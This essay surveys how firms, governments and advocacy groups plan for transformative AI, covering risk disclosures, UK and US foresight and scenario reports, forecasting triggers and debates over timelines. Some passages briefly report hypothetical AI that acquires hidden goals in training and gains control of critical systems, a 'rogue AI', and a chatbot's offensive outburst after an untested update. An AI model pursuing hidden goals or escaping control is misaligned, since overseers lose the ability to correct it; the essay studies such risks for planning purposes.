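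He blames the lack of planning partly on talk of superintelligence, which both believers and sceptics treat as impossible to plan for. If the only choices are planning for superintelligence and planning for nothing, he writes, "nothing always wins". He also found that people underestimate current AI. Even in large audiences, hardly anyone had spent the ten hours or so that he thinks it takes to learn what the best systems can do. When AI passes a test that people once thought only a human could pass, many turn to something it still does badly.

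He recommends scenario planning, in which managers describe several possible futures and check how their strategy would do in each. The disclosures quoted above cover only part of the range of futures he describes. Palantir's warning fits a future in which AI stalls, and Essex's fits one in which AI improves enough that some tenants lose their jobs.

One objection is that a company gains little from preparing for a world in which its market may not exist. Suppose a board thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving and the company would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Preparations that pay off only if AGI comes and the company survives have a 2% chance of being useful, so to be worthwhile, their benefit in that case would have to be at least 50 times their cost. Shareholders may also not want the company to prepare, because if they expect AGI, they can buy shares in AI companies themselves.

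This is a good argument against an AGI department at the shipping line, but it does not apply to Mollick's other three futures. If the board puts the chance of exponential improvement without AGI at 30%, and the company's chance of surviving it at 80%, preparations for it need a benefit of only about four times their cost to be worthwhile. Even a company that expects its market to disappear could prepare by signing a five-year lease instead of a 20-year one, or by paying out cash to shareholders rather than building a factory.

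Shorter commitments also do reasonably well if AI disappoints, which makes them easier to defend to a board than a forecast of AGI. *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade* (Estrada, 2025) reports similar advice from McKinsey's finance chief, who recommended actions that help in any scenario. The advice concerned uncertainty about trade and policy, for which companies apparently find this kind of planning natural.

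### Buying tools and building data centres

Most companies that buy AI tools pay by subscription or by use, and can stop within a year or so if the tools disappoint. A few very large technology companies are instead building the data centres that run AI, and can't recover that money by cancelling a contract. The St. Louis Fed cites research by Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li, which found that companies with a positive view of AI, especially the largest technology companies, account for most of the recent growth in capital spending and research. Because these companies have invested so much, their stated expectations are easier to believe.

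It is harder to say exactly what companies building data centres expect from AI. Their chips are likely to be out of date after about five years. To earn a 10% annual return on $100 billion of chips in that time, a company needs about $26 billion a year from them after running costs. AI would have to become an enormous business to support many investments of that size, but it could do so as better office software, without AGI or any change in the economy's growth rate. The plans of companies trying to build AGI are better evidence of whether they expect either than the size of their data centres.

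Fear of competitors also drives spending. The Irish Times' *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025) quotes a remark that some leaders ask, "What if my competitor solves it first?" A company that thinks advanced AI is unlikely may still build data centres if going without them would ruin it. As in Maresca's model of households racing to save, competitors could then together spend more than any of their forecasts would justify.

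Electricity companies are investing over a longer period, because a power station can run for 40 years. Greaves found that 10 of the 31 utilities in the S&P 500 had added AI's growing use of power to their risk disclosures. Southern Company, one of the largest, attributes most of an unusual rise in expected demand to data centres, including those for AI. Pinnacle West Capital warns that it may have to invest before it receives any return from such customers. NRG Energy and Vistra list reasons why the demand might never come, including more efficient technology and changes in government policy. These companies have included AI in assumptions that run for decades, as a source of demand for electricity, and the risk they describe is that this demand will be too low.

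## Governments: foresight, national strategy and contingency plans

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have to think about the 2040s and 2050s, because equipment such as submarines can stay in service for decades. Some publish foresight reports on that period. These reports are a good place to look for mentions of transformative AI, because they are meant to cover unfamiliar futures and, unlike pension projections, don't need a single growth rate.

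The best-known government foresight series is Global Trends, which the US National Intelligence Council began publishing in 1997, with a new edition every four years to help each administration write its security strategy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the council, published the seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040*, in 2021. Its technology chapter defines AGI as a system that may one day match a human's capacity to understand and learn. But the benefits it forecasts from AI by 2040, listed in the online version, ODNI's *Structural Forces*, are those of better tools, such as safer transport, personalised education and higher crop yields. None of the report's five scenarios is built around AGI; they explore other questions, including whether democracies recover their strength and whether the United States and China find a way to coexist.

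No later edition of Global Trends has appeared. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote the reports.

The British equivalent, the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (September 2024), looks further ahead and identifies 22 trends likely to shape the world until 2055. It lists the growing dependence of societies and economies on automation and AI alongside migration, pollution and food shortages. That trend could describe a world with somewhat better software or one where AI does nearly all the work, and a defence planner would need to know which. The report's five scenarios are about the future world order. In one, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK explores possible future where Russia wins China leads*, Russia wins the war in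 Ukraine and China becomes the dominant power.

National strategies and risk registers bear more directly on decisions. The White House's late-2025 security strategy lists AI and quantum computing among the technologies in which the United States must lead, but it doesn't discuss AGI. Britain's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for dozens of emergencies, and public bodies use it to decide what to prepare for. The 2025 edition covers acute emergencies such as floods and pandemics, and leaves AI mostly to a separate analysis of chronic risks, which build up over years. If AI eliminated many office jobs within a few months, that would be an emergency, but the government classes job losses from AI as a chronic risk.

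### A scenario in which AI outperforms experts by 2030

Advanced AI has a much larger role in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. Three of its five scenarios include AGI by 2030, if AGI means AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Two reach that level, and in the third, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the mildest scenario, "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of them.

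Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the Take-Off scenario in more detail. From 2029, AI makes decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs in years, while the United States and China race each other and neglect safety. The AI systems have picked up hidden goals during training and have significant control over critical systems.

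| Document | Looks ahead to | Where advanced AI appears | Does a decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends 2040 (US, 2021) | 2040 | AGI has a definition in the technology chapter | No |
| Global Strategic Trends (UK, 2024) | 2055 | AI dependence is one of 22 trends | Not directly, though planners can test defence plans against the report |
| National Security Strategy (US, 2025) | No fixed date | AI is a technology to lead in | Support for American AI, but nothing specific to AGI |
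| National Risk Register (UK, 2025) | The next few years | AI is mostly in a separate analysis | Emergency planning, but not for AGI |
| AI Scenarios 2030 (UK, 2026) | 2030 | AGI exists in three of five scenarios | Not directly, though departments can test policies against it |

Oddly, the document with the shortest horizon expects the most from AI. This is partly because Global Trends 2040 came out before ChatGPT, but the difference in subject matters more. Writing a report on the world in 2055 is like answering an open-ended question, so AGI may not come up, whereas the topic of a report on AI scenarios prompts its writers to consider it. The AI scenarios report shows that British officials take AGI seriously when asked about AI, but not that they think of it when planning other things, such as hospitals.

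The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes to close that gap by making the scenarios a "shared baseline" for long-term planning across departments. The OBR's 50-year projections, published the same summer, include no scenario like Take-Off.

Departments are supposed to check whether each plan still works in all five futures, and to decide what they would measure to find out which one is approaching. Suppose a tax authority wants to train several thousand inspectors over ten years. The plan might save £100 million in futures where AI remains an assistant, and waste £60 million in futures where AI does the inspectors' work. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so the authority can't calculate an expected gain. But it can calculate the probability *p* of the second kind of future at which the plan stops being worthwhile:

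(1 − *p*) × 100 = *p* × 60

This gives *p* = 62.5%. The officials then only have to agree on whether the true figure is above or below that, which is easier than agreeing on a forecast.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

American leaders paid far more attention to AI in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump hosted the heads of large technology companies, who signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. On 4 October, he put Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Trump wrote that many people call the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. That description is close to the definition of transformative AI, although Trump attributed it to others.

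Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence", in an executive order reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence", so it covers even a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. The term is therefore little evidence of what officials expect, and anyone who searches federal documents for it to find out whether they are planning for AI beyond human ability will now get many irrelevant results.

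The Force's first task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Force's charter also directs it to review how the government learns of AI incidents and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. This is the closest the new initiatives come to contingency planning.

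Clayton emphasizes competition. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on AI, but according to Cybernews, Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI.

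The Justice Department followed by announcing its own task force on 5 November, which will coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI and settle overlaps between investigations. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new group takes over the cases and staff of an AI task force set up in January. Prosecuting fraud and espionage that involve AI doesn't require anyone to assume that AI will transform the economy.

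1news.az's *Белый дом*, which relays a White House fact sheet, puts federal funding for the Genesis Mission at more than $5 billion. The mission uses AI to speed up research in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing. Like the power stations that utilities are building for data centres, this spending assumes that AI will be useful. A government that took the president's comparison with the industrial revolution literally would also need to know what happens to income tax if wages collapse, and none of these initiatives addresses that. Governments may have secret plans, since they rarely publish their contingency plans for war either, so the public record shows only the work they have announced.

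### Short timelines as a contingency

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in April, offers advice on how to turn attention to AGI into plans. It reviews existing forecasts rather than making new ones. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

They advise officials not to plan around a single date for AGI. They consider the shift towards earlier dates, which appears across several forecasting methods, a strong signal, but any particular year a weak one. In the surveys of AI researchers they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median date for the similar-sounding milestone of full automation of labour was 2116.

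The researchers want forecasts to supply scenarios, as in defence planning. Officials prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely either is. They ask whether the event is plausible, whether it would matter a great deal, and whether the country is unprepared. The researchers think AGI within a few years meets all three criteria, partly because some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, similarly concluded that governments must prepare for a range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

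Officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because knowing that something has a 20% chance of happening isn't enough for them to decide what to do about it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. Officials can then compare the forecasts for each strategy and choose a policy.

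They also recommend different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond to capabilities that AI has demonstrated, even before it is sold, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses or falling wages appear in the data, if the means of delivering it are already in place.

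### From an observation to a new assumption

Waiting for evidence works only if officials have decided in advance what evidence would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues argue, for example, that planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI could complete multi-week software projects on its own, or if more than half of AI research were automated.

The software trigger depends on how "multi-week" is defined. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that the best AI completes about half the time. The Government Office for Science reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled about every three months. If "multi-week" means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, AI needed another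 2.7 doublings after February, which at the same pace would have taken about eight months, until the autumn of 2026.

Officials might insist on 80% success, because a system that fails half the time isn't much use. If AI is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, a system that completes half of all 80-hour projects will complete 80% of projects only if they last 26 hours or less. To complete 80% of 80-hour projects, it would have to complete half of all projects lasting about 250 hours, which would take another five months on the same trend. Two officials who agreed to the trigger could therefore disagree for months about whether AI had met it, if one required 50% success and the other 80%.

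Governments may also have no way to measure whether this trigger has been met. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so a test for this trigger would need much longer projects that AI developers haven't seen.

Suppose that evaluators build such a test and AI passes. An official who gave AGI by 2031 a 20% chance now has to decide how far to move. She had thought that AI would very probably pass by now if AGI were that close (90%), and might well pass even if it weren't (40%). Her new probability is

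(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%

If the planner had thought that AI had an 80% chance of passing even on the slower timeline, the result would have raised her estimate only to 22%. A good trigger is therefore one that AI probably wouldn't reach if the planner's current assumptions were right. By late 2026, multi-week software projects may have been too close to the existing trend to be a good trigger.

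The observation also has to change something more specific than a date, such as an assumption in a plan. A defence ministry's cybersecurity plan might allow 30 days to install software fixes because it assumes that an attacker needs a skilled team and several months to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack. If AI can do weeks of programming unaided, that assumption is doubtful. The ministry would have its security staff check whether AI can write attacks as well as ordinary software, and whether it helps defenders as much as attackers. If attackers gain more, the ministry might cut the deadline to three days and would then have to pay for more staff or automatic updates. AI would then have changed a decision, which answers the fourth question.

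Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what each milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify in advance. Sarma and colleagues' scheme therefore requires officials to review an assumption when a trigger occurs, but allows them to keep it.

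The US government has a threshold with more definite consequences. Under an order that Trump signed in June, the National Security Agency uses a secret test to decide whether a new model counts as a frontier model, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A company that has joined the voluntary scheme has committed not to simply release such a model, and can ask in advance whether one in development is likely to qualify. This shows that a government can attach a procedure to a measured capability, but this procedure governs how companies release models and doesn't require any department to revisit its plans.

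### What officials could reasonably object

Governments have limited time to prepare for AI alongside many other unlikely catastrophes, including solar storms, engineered pandemics and nuclear accidents. A minister who spent two days a year rehearsing for each of 100 such risks would use up 200 working days. People often argue that preparing too little for AGI would do far more harm than preparing too much, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending. The harm from preparing too much is also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the useful inventions that a premature regulation prevented.

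Planners can reduce the competition by preparing for consequences that several causes share. A faster way to pay people who lose their jobs would help after either a financial crisis or a leap in AI. Exercises on the failure of critical computer systems are useful whether the cause is a rogue AI, a hostile state or a faulty update.

A second objection is that nobody can plan for AGI because nobody can define it. AI might be expert at programming and still fail at simple physical reasoning, and a system that exceeds people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or a long way off, depending on what the other 20% involves. An "AGI plan" could therefore have little substance. A 2023 UK government paper on frontier AI offers one answer, because it attributes a model's risks to its capabilities and to how people use it. Officials can plan for AI that writes cyberattacks, or for AI that does most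 office work, without deciding whether either is AGI.

A government can have a well-defined scenario and still be unprepared for it. The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* acknowledges that earlier editions foresaw new diseases and even imagined a pandemic, but without a full picture of how disruptive one could be. Imagining a pandemic was not the same as working out which supplies would run short or who would order more.

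The usual reply to both objections is that triggers and exercises cost little. Suppose a small monitoring team and an annual exercise together cost £1 million a year. They would pay for themselves if each year they had a 1 in 200 chance of prompting a decision that saved £200 million, a modest sum for a national government. This is a convincing case for monitoring and exercises, but not for the preparations that a trigger is supposed to start, which can be expensive and slow.

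Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work. If a new system takes four years to build and the trigger comes only two years before the system is needed, the government has to start work two years before the trigger. Sarma and colleagues accept that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time.

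## Organisations that plan around transformative AI

Some organisations think about transformative AI every day because their work is to build it or prepare for it. They include AI companies, the philanthropists who fund research on AI risk, and the advisers who steer people into that research. Their plans show what happens when organisations include AGI in their assumptions, and also what can go wrong when people think about one event all the time.

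### Targets, grants and career advice

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as using it to speed up AI research. If AI can improve AI, the first company to automate its own AI research could pull ahead in everything else, which gives OpenAI a reason to automate research before law or driving.

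AGI also appears in contracts. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treats AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a definition that very popular office software might meet. The institute also argues that AI companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment, so a company's public target for AGI may be earlier than the date its staff expect.

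The plans of government AI safety institutes, such as the one Britain set up in 2023, depend less on when AGI arrives. An institute that tests new models for dangerous abilities has to be ready for the next model whether AGI is two years away or 20.

Funders have put a lot of work into estimating when transformative AI will arrive. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced hundreds of pages of technical reports that dealt almost entirely with the year of arrival. Several of the reports came from Open Philanthropy.

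80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. Even so, it kept covering many other subjects for about nine years before announcing, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), that it would organise its work around AI.

The new strategy changed decisions at 80,000 Hours, which planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and to hire more people to find candidates for AI jobs. Its job board would still list other work, because adding a listing takes almost no time, whereas writing an article on an unrelated subject leaves less time for articles on AI.

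In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours called it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030. After January 2026, it changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now considered AGI more likely in 2030–35 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above half. It kept the same strategy, which is reasonable if AGI in 2033 calls for much the same work as AGI in 2029. But if the strategy stayed the same after every such delay, it would no longer depend on the forecast.

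80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that the plan was failing. A reader called untanglerfish wanted it to also promise to return to its old focus if AI investment or test results fell below stated levels. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers to governments.

By May 2026, 80,000 Hours' career advice allowed for more than one possible date for AGI. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Todd, a co-founder, describes three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He says not everyone needs to bet on the earliest, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different influence today.

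### Charities whose benefits come late

80,000 Hours advises other organisations, whatever their cause, to check whether they are acting in line with their best guess about AI timelines and whether they should favour work that brings results sooner. This matters most to charities whose benefits are decades away.

Imagine a health charity that can buy either mosquito nets, which protect children this year, or hepatitis B vaccines for newborns, which prevent liver cancers that mostly appear in middle age. Suppose that each pound prevents the same number of deaths either way, but that the cancer deaths would come 40 years from now. At the pension saver's odds of 5% a year, the chance that AGI will still not have arrived by then is

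0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

If AGI always brought a cure for liver cancer, the vaccines would keep only 13% of their value and the charity should buy nets. If the cure reached only half of these patients because poor countries couldn't pay for it, the vaccines would keep about 56% of their value (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5). So the charity needs to estimate who would receive the cure as well as when AGI will arrive.

For an animal welfare charity, AGI could make slow work either more or less valuable. Persuading a supermarket to stop selling eggs from caged hens helps within a few years. Changing the law or public attitudes takes longer, and AI might make the effort unnecessary by finding a cheap way to produce meat without animals. But if the laws and attitudes that exist when AGI arrives tend to last, changing them beforehand could be the charity's most valuable work. 80,000 Hours similarly explains its own hurry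 by pointing to a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms are set.

### Why the dates are so spread out

An organisation can go wrong by treating its best guess of when transformative AI will arrive as a fixed date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written in early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should have broad timelines, with probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones.

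He first chooses the event he will try to date, which is the point at which AI changes civilisation, for example by making half of all people permanently unemployable or by doubling the speed of technological progress. He chose it because work that produces results before that point is fairly safe, while AI is likely to disrupt anything that would produce them later.

Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These are different milestones, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap between the dates. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to be nearly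 sure that equally capable people with estimates outside it are wrong.

Individual forecasters are also much less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, with a 10% chance that it arrives before 2027 and a 10% chance that it is more than about 25 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is from three to 100 years away.

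Ord's argument from disagreement has a weakness, because forecasters who read the same essays and go to the same conferences may make the same errors. Combining their forecasts would then give a wide range still centred on the wrong decade.

If Ord is right about the spread of possible arrival dates, a plan built on the median will usually prepare for the wrong period. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. They would have no protection against an early arrival and would miss opportunities that exist only if AI comes late.

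If transformative AI arrives late, the world will also have changed more by then. By 2035 different companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have transformed the politics of AI. Ord therefore advises people who take a late arrival seriously to be wary of plans that depend on who holds power today.

He considers two ways officials might misuse this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date they like best, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear, when only the crudest responses will be left.

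### Planning for early and late arrival

Suppose a funder accepts Kokotajlo's odds and has a budget to spend on two projects. One runs emergency exercises for governments. It is worth 10 units of benefit if transformative AI arrives before January 2029, 5 if it arrives in the next presidential term and 2 if it arrives later, because the lessons go out of date. The other sets up a PhD programme, which achieves nothing before 2033 but is worth 20 units if transformative AI arrives after that. Both projects have diminishing returns, with half the budget buying 70% of the benefit.

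| Transformative AI arrives | Probability | All on exercises | All on the PhD programme | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Later | 37% | 2 | 20 | 15.4 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 5.3 | 7.4 | 8.9 |

Kokotajlo's median date falls in the middle period, when the exercises do best. A funder who planned for that date would spend everything on the exercises and end up with the lowest average of the three options. Splitting the money gives the highest average, even though it is not the best choice in any single period.

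This result depends partly on diminishing returns and partly on when AI is likely to arrive. If half the money bought only half the benefit, the split would average 6.3 and the PhD programme alone would do better, despite its 63% chance of achieving nothing. If the chance of arrival after January 2033 were below about 29%, the exercises alone would do better than the PhD programme alone. Someone who agreed with Amodei that powerful AI will almost certainly arrive by 2030 should spend nearly everything on the exercises.

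The community as a whole needs to cover both cases, but each person can focus on one. For example, one person can run exercises while another spends six years on a doctorate. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too little work whose benefits would come late.

He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, which also raises the value of acting immediately, sometimes by more than the risk of being too late does. Taking both into account, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it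 about half the time.

### When everything depends on one event

Ord once thought there was no time left for him to write another book, and now believes he gave that argument too much weight. His experience suggests that constant attention to AGI can lead people to neglect slow work. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to people in poverty, took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members. A founder who expected the world to change within five years might never have started it.

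People who think about AGI constantly may judge everything by its effect on AGI. When 80,000 Hours decides what to work on, it now asks, "How much does this work help make AI go better?" A critic objected that the organisation had stopped comparing problems and was acting as if the analysis were finished. Koehler, replying for 80,000 Hours, said that organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal to do good. That is true, but an organisation that does little research on other problems is less likely to notice if one of them becomes more urgent.

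The AI Now Institute makes a broader political criticism, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing so. The same reasoning could justify ending public funding for science. The institute argues that people who promised a technological fix for a social problem used to at least have to explain how it would work, whereas AGI can supposedly solve anything and nobody has to say how. Nurses and others with expertise in a field then lose influence to people who know about AI.

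The argument is powerful because the possible benefit is so large. If AGI would bring a million units of benefit, even a 1% chance of it is worth 10,000 units, more than a certain gain of 5,000 from cutting emissions. But the value of a particular data centre depends on how much it raises the chance of success, not on the chance of AGI itself. If it raises that chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, it is worth 10 units. Ord's broad timelines also strengthen the case for cutting emissions, because they leave a 50% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2038, and emissions cuts keep their full value until it does.

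The institute also points out that governments have invested in AI too early in the past. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed even by its own standards.

Shared attention can also look like evidence. In an interview, Todd said he had heard from people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI that AI tools were doing more and more of their work, and that they expected research to speed up (80,000 Hours). Suppose someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance hears this from three friends, and thinks each report is twice as likely if AGI really is that close. If the reports are independent, her estimate should rise to

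(0.2 × 2³) / (0.2 × 2³ + 0.8) = 67%

If all three are repeating one impression circulating in the industry, she should count it once and raise her estimate only to 33%.

Surveys of experts can have the same problem. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys in which about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who think AGI is a silly subject were probably less likely to attend or to answer.

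### Competing views of history

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over AGI is mostly about how technology changes over long periods, rather than about AI itself. Those who think AI will transform society tend to believe that machines can be intelligent, that very long historical trends are a guide to the future, and that progress will keep accelerating. Sceptics reject at least one of these beliefs, and no experiment can settle whether the beliefs are true.

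People who expect growth to continue and people who expect it to level off have both made poor predictions from trends. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks most growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, expected internet use to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

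In a more recent extrapolation, Todd says in his interview that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, and that three more years of that growth seem to imply something like AGI. Such growth would multiply revenue by 1,000, taking a company from $10 billion to $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world economy. It is hard to see what except AGI could earn that much. One could conclude either that AGI is close or that the growth must slow down, and the revenue figures alone can't show which is right.

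However, planners don't need to settle all of Fisher and Severini's questions. An AI that doubled the speed of technological progress would upset a 30-year plan whether or not philosophers called it intelligent. Progress wouldn't have to accelerate forever to upset the plan, either. Tests such as METR's can show whether the trend has held so far, so part of the dispute is technical.

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AGI can help bring it about. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to be first, and if it arrives, it will be largely because enough of them believed it would. So when an AI company forecasts AGI, it is partly stating what it intends to do.

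### How much proof a wild claim needs

Many people think that the claim that transformative AI will arrive within decades is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky had the same reaction at first and tried to work out what justified it. He suggests that when a claim seems "too wild", there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For instance, most start-ups that expect to be the next Google are wrong, so a founder has to explain why hers is different.

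Karnofsky applied several such tests to transformative AI. One starts from the odds that any given century is the most important in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there may be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, so those odds are very low. They are lower still if civilisation lasts for billions of years, but Karnofsky replies that we would then be living very near its beginning, since it is only about 10,000 years old, and that this makes our time likelier to be among the most important. If humanity takes the decisive step of spreading across the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, the odds for any one of them are about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate. He adds that recent times look unusual in other ways, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, but much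 of the case still has to rest on specific evidence about AI.

Another test uses only the length of time that people have been trying. A classic formula, Laplace's rule, says that after *N* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*N* + *m* + 1)

If AI research began in 1956, it had gone 65 years without producing AGI by 2021 (*N* = 65), and the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or 19%. After 1,000 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 15 years would have been 1.5%. Decades of failure are weaker evidence against AGI than they seem because the field is still young. The Open Philanthropy report on this method used more cautious assumptions and estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

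A third test is economic growth, which has stayed at a few percent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky answers that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and that one model extending this pattern predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He doesn't put much weight on the dates. Fisher and Severini would object that the two camps disagree about exactly this kind of long-range projection.

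Karnofsky's best argument is that anyone who rejects every claim that sounds wild would be certain to miss AI transforming the world, even if they lived in the century when it happened. This is a reason to examine a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is right. Karnofsky also disclosed that his own organisation produced the reports behind three of his four main tests. Those three are the most favourable to taking AI seriously now.

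### Whether to prepare for a speculative risk

Even a forecast that deserves attention may not justify a policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could tell us. For example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war isn't speculative, because further observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor classify as speculative the risk of an AI catastrophically pursuing goals its makers never intended.

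They oppose basing policy on probabilities for such a catastrophe. An insurer can use records of past accidents to price car insurance, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record, and estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude. Precautions can also do harm. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that others can reasonably reject.

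Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare by building resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help however AI turns out.

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, replies by rejecting the distinction between speculative and ordinary risks. Forecasters on Metaculus also disagree about nuclear war, with a quarter putting the chance of one before 2050 below 16% and another quarter putting it above 40%. In early March 2020, many people dismissed a Covid pandemic as speculative because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as well in other countries as it had in Wuhan. The group argues that people shouldn't treat something as safe just because they are very unsure whether it is dangerous.

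The group acknowledges that Covid is a convenient example, since many scares come to nothing. But its argument doesn't depend on AI arriving soon. People now regret that earlier generations overused antibiotics and built too few houses, and our children could feel the same about how we handled AI, even if the crisis is 50 years away.

The two sides disagree most about whether clear evidence will come in time. Astronomers could watch YR4 for years at little cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to give similar warning, because organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, which could leave too little time to respond. It also doubts that companies will be that careful, citing the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after its owner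 released an untested update.

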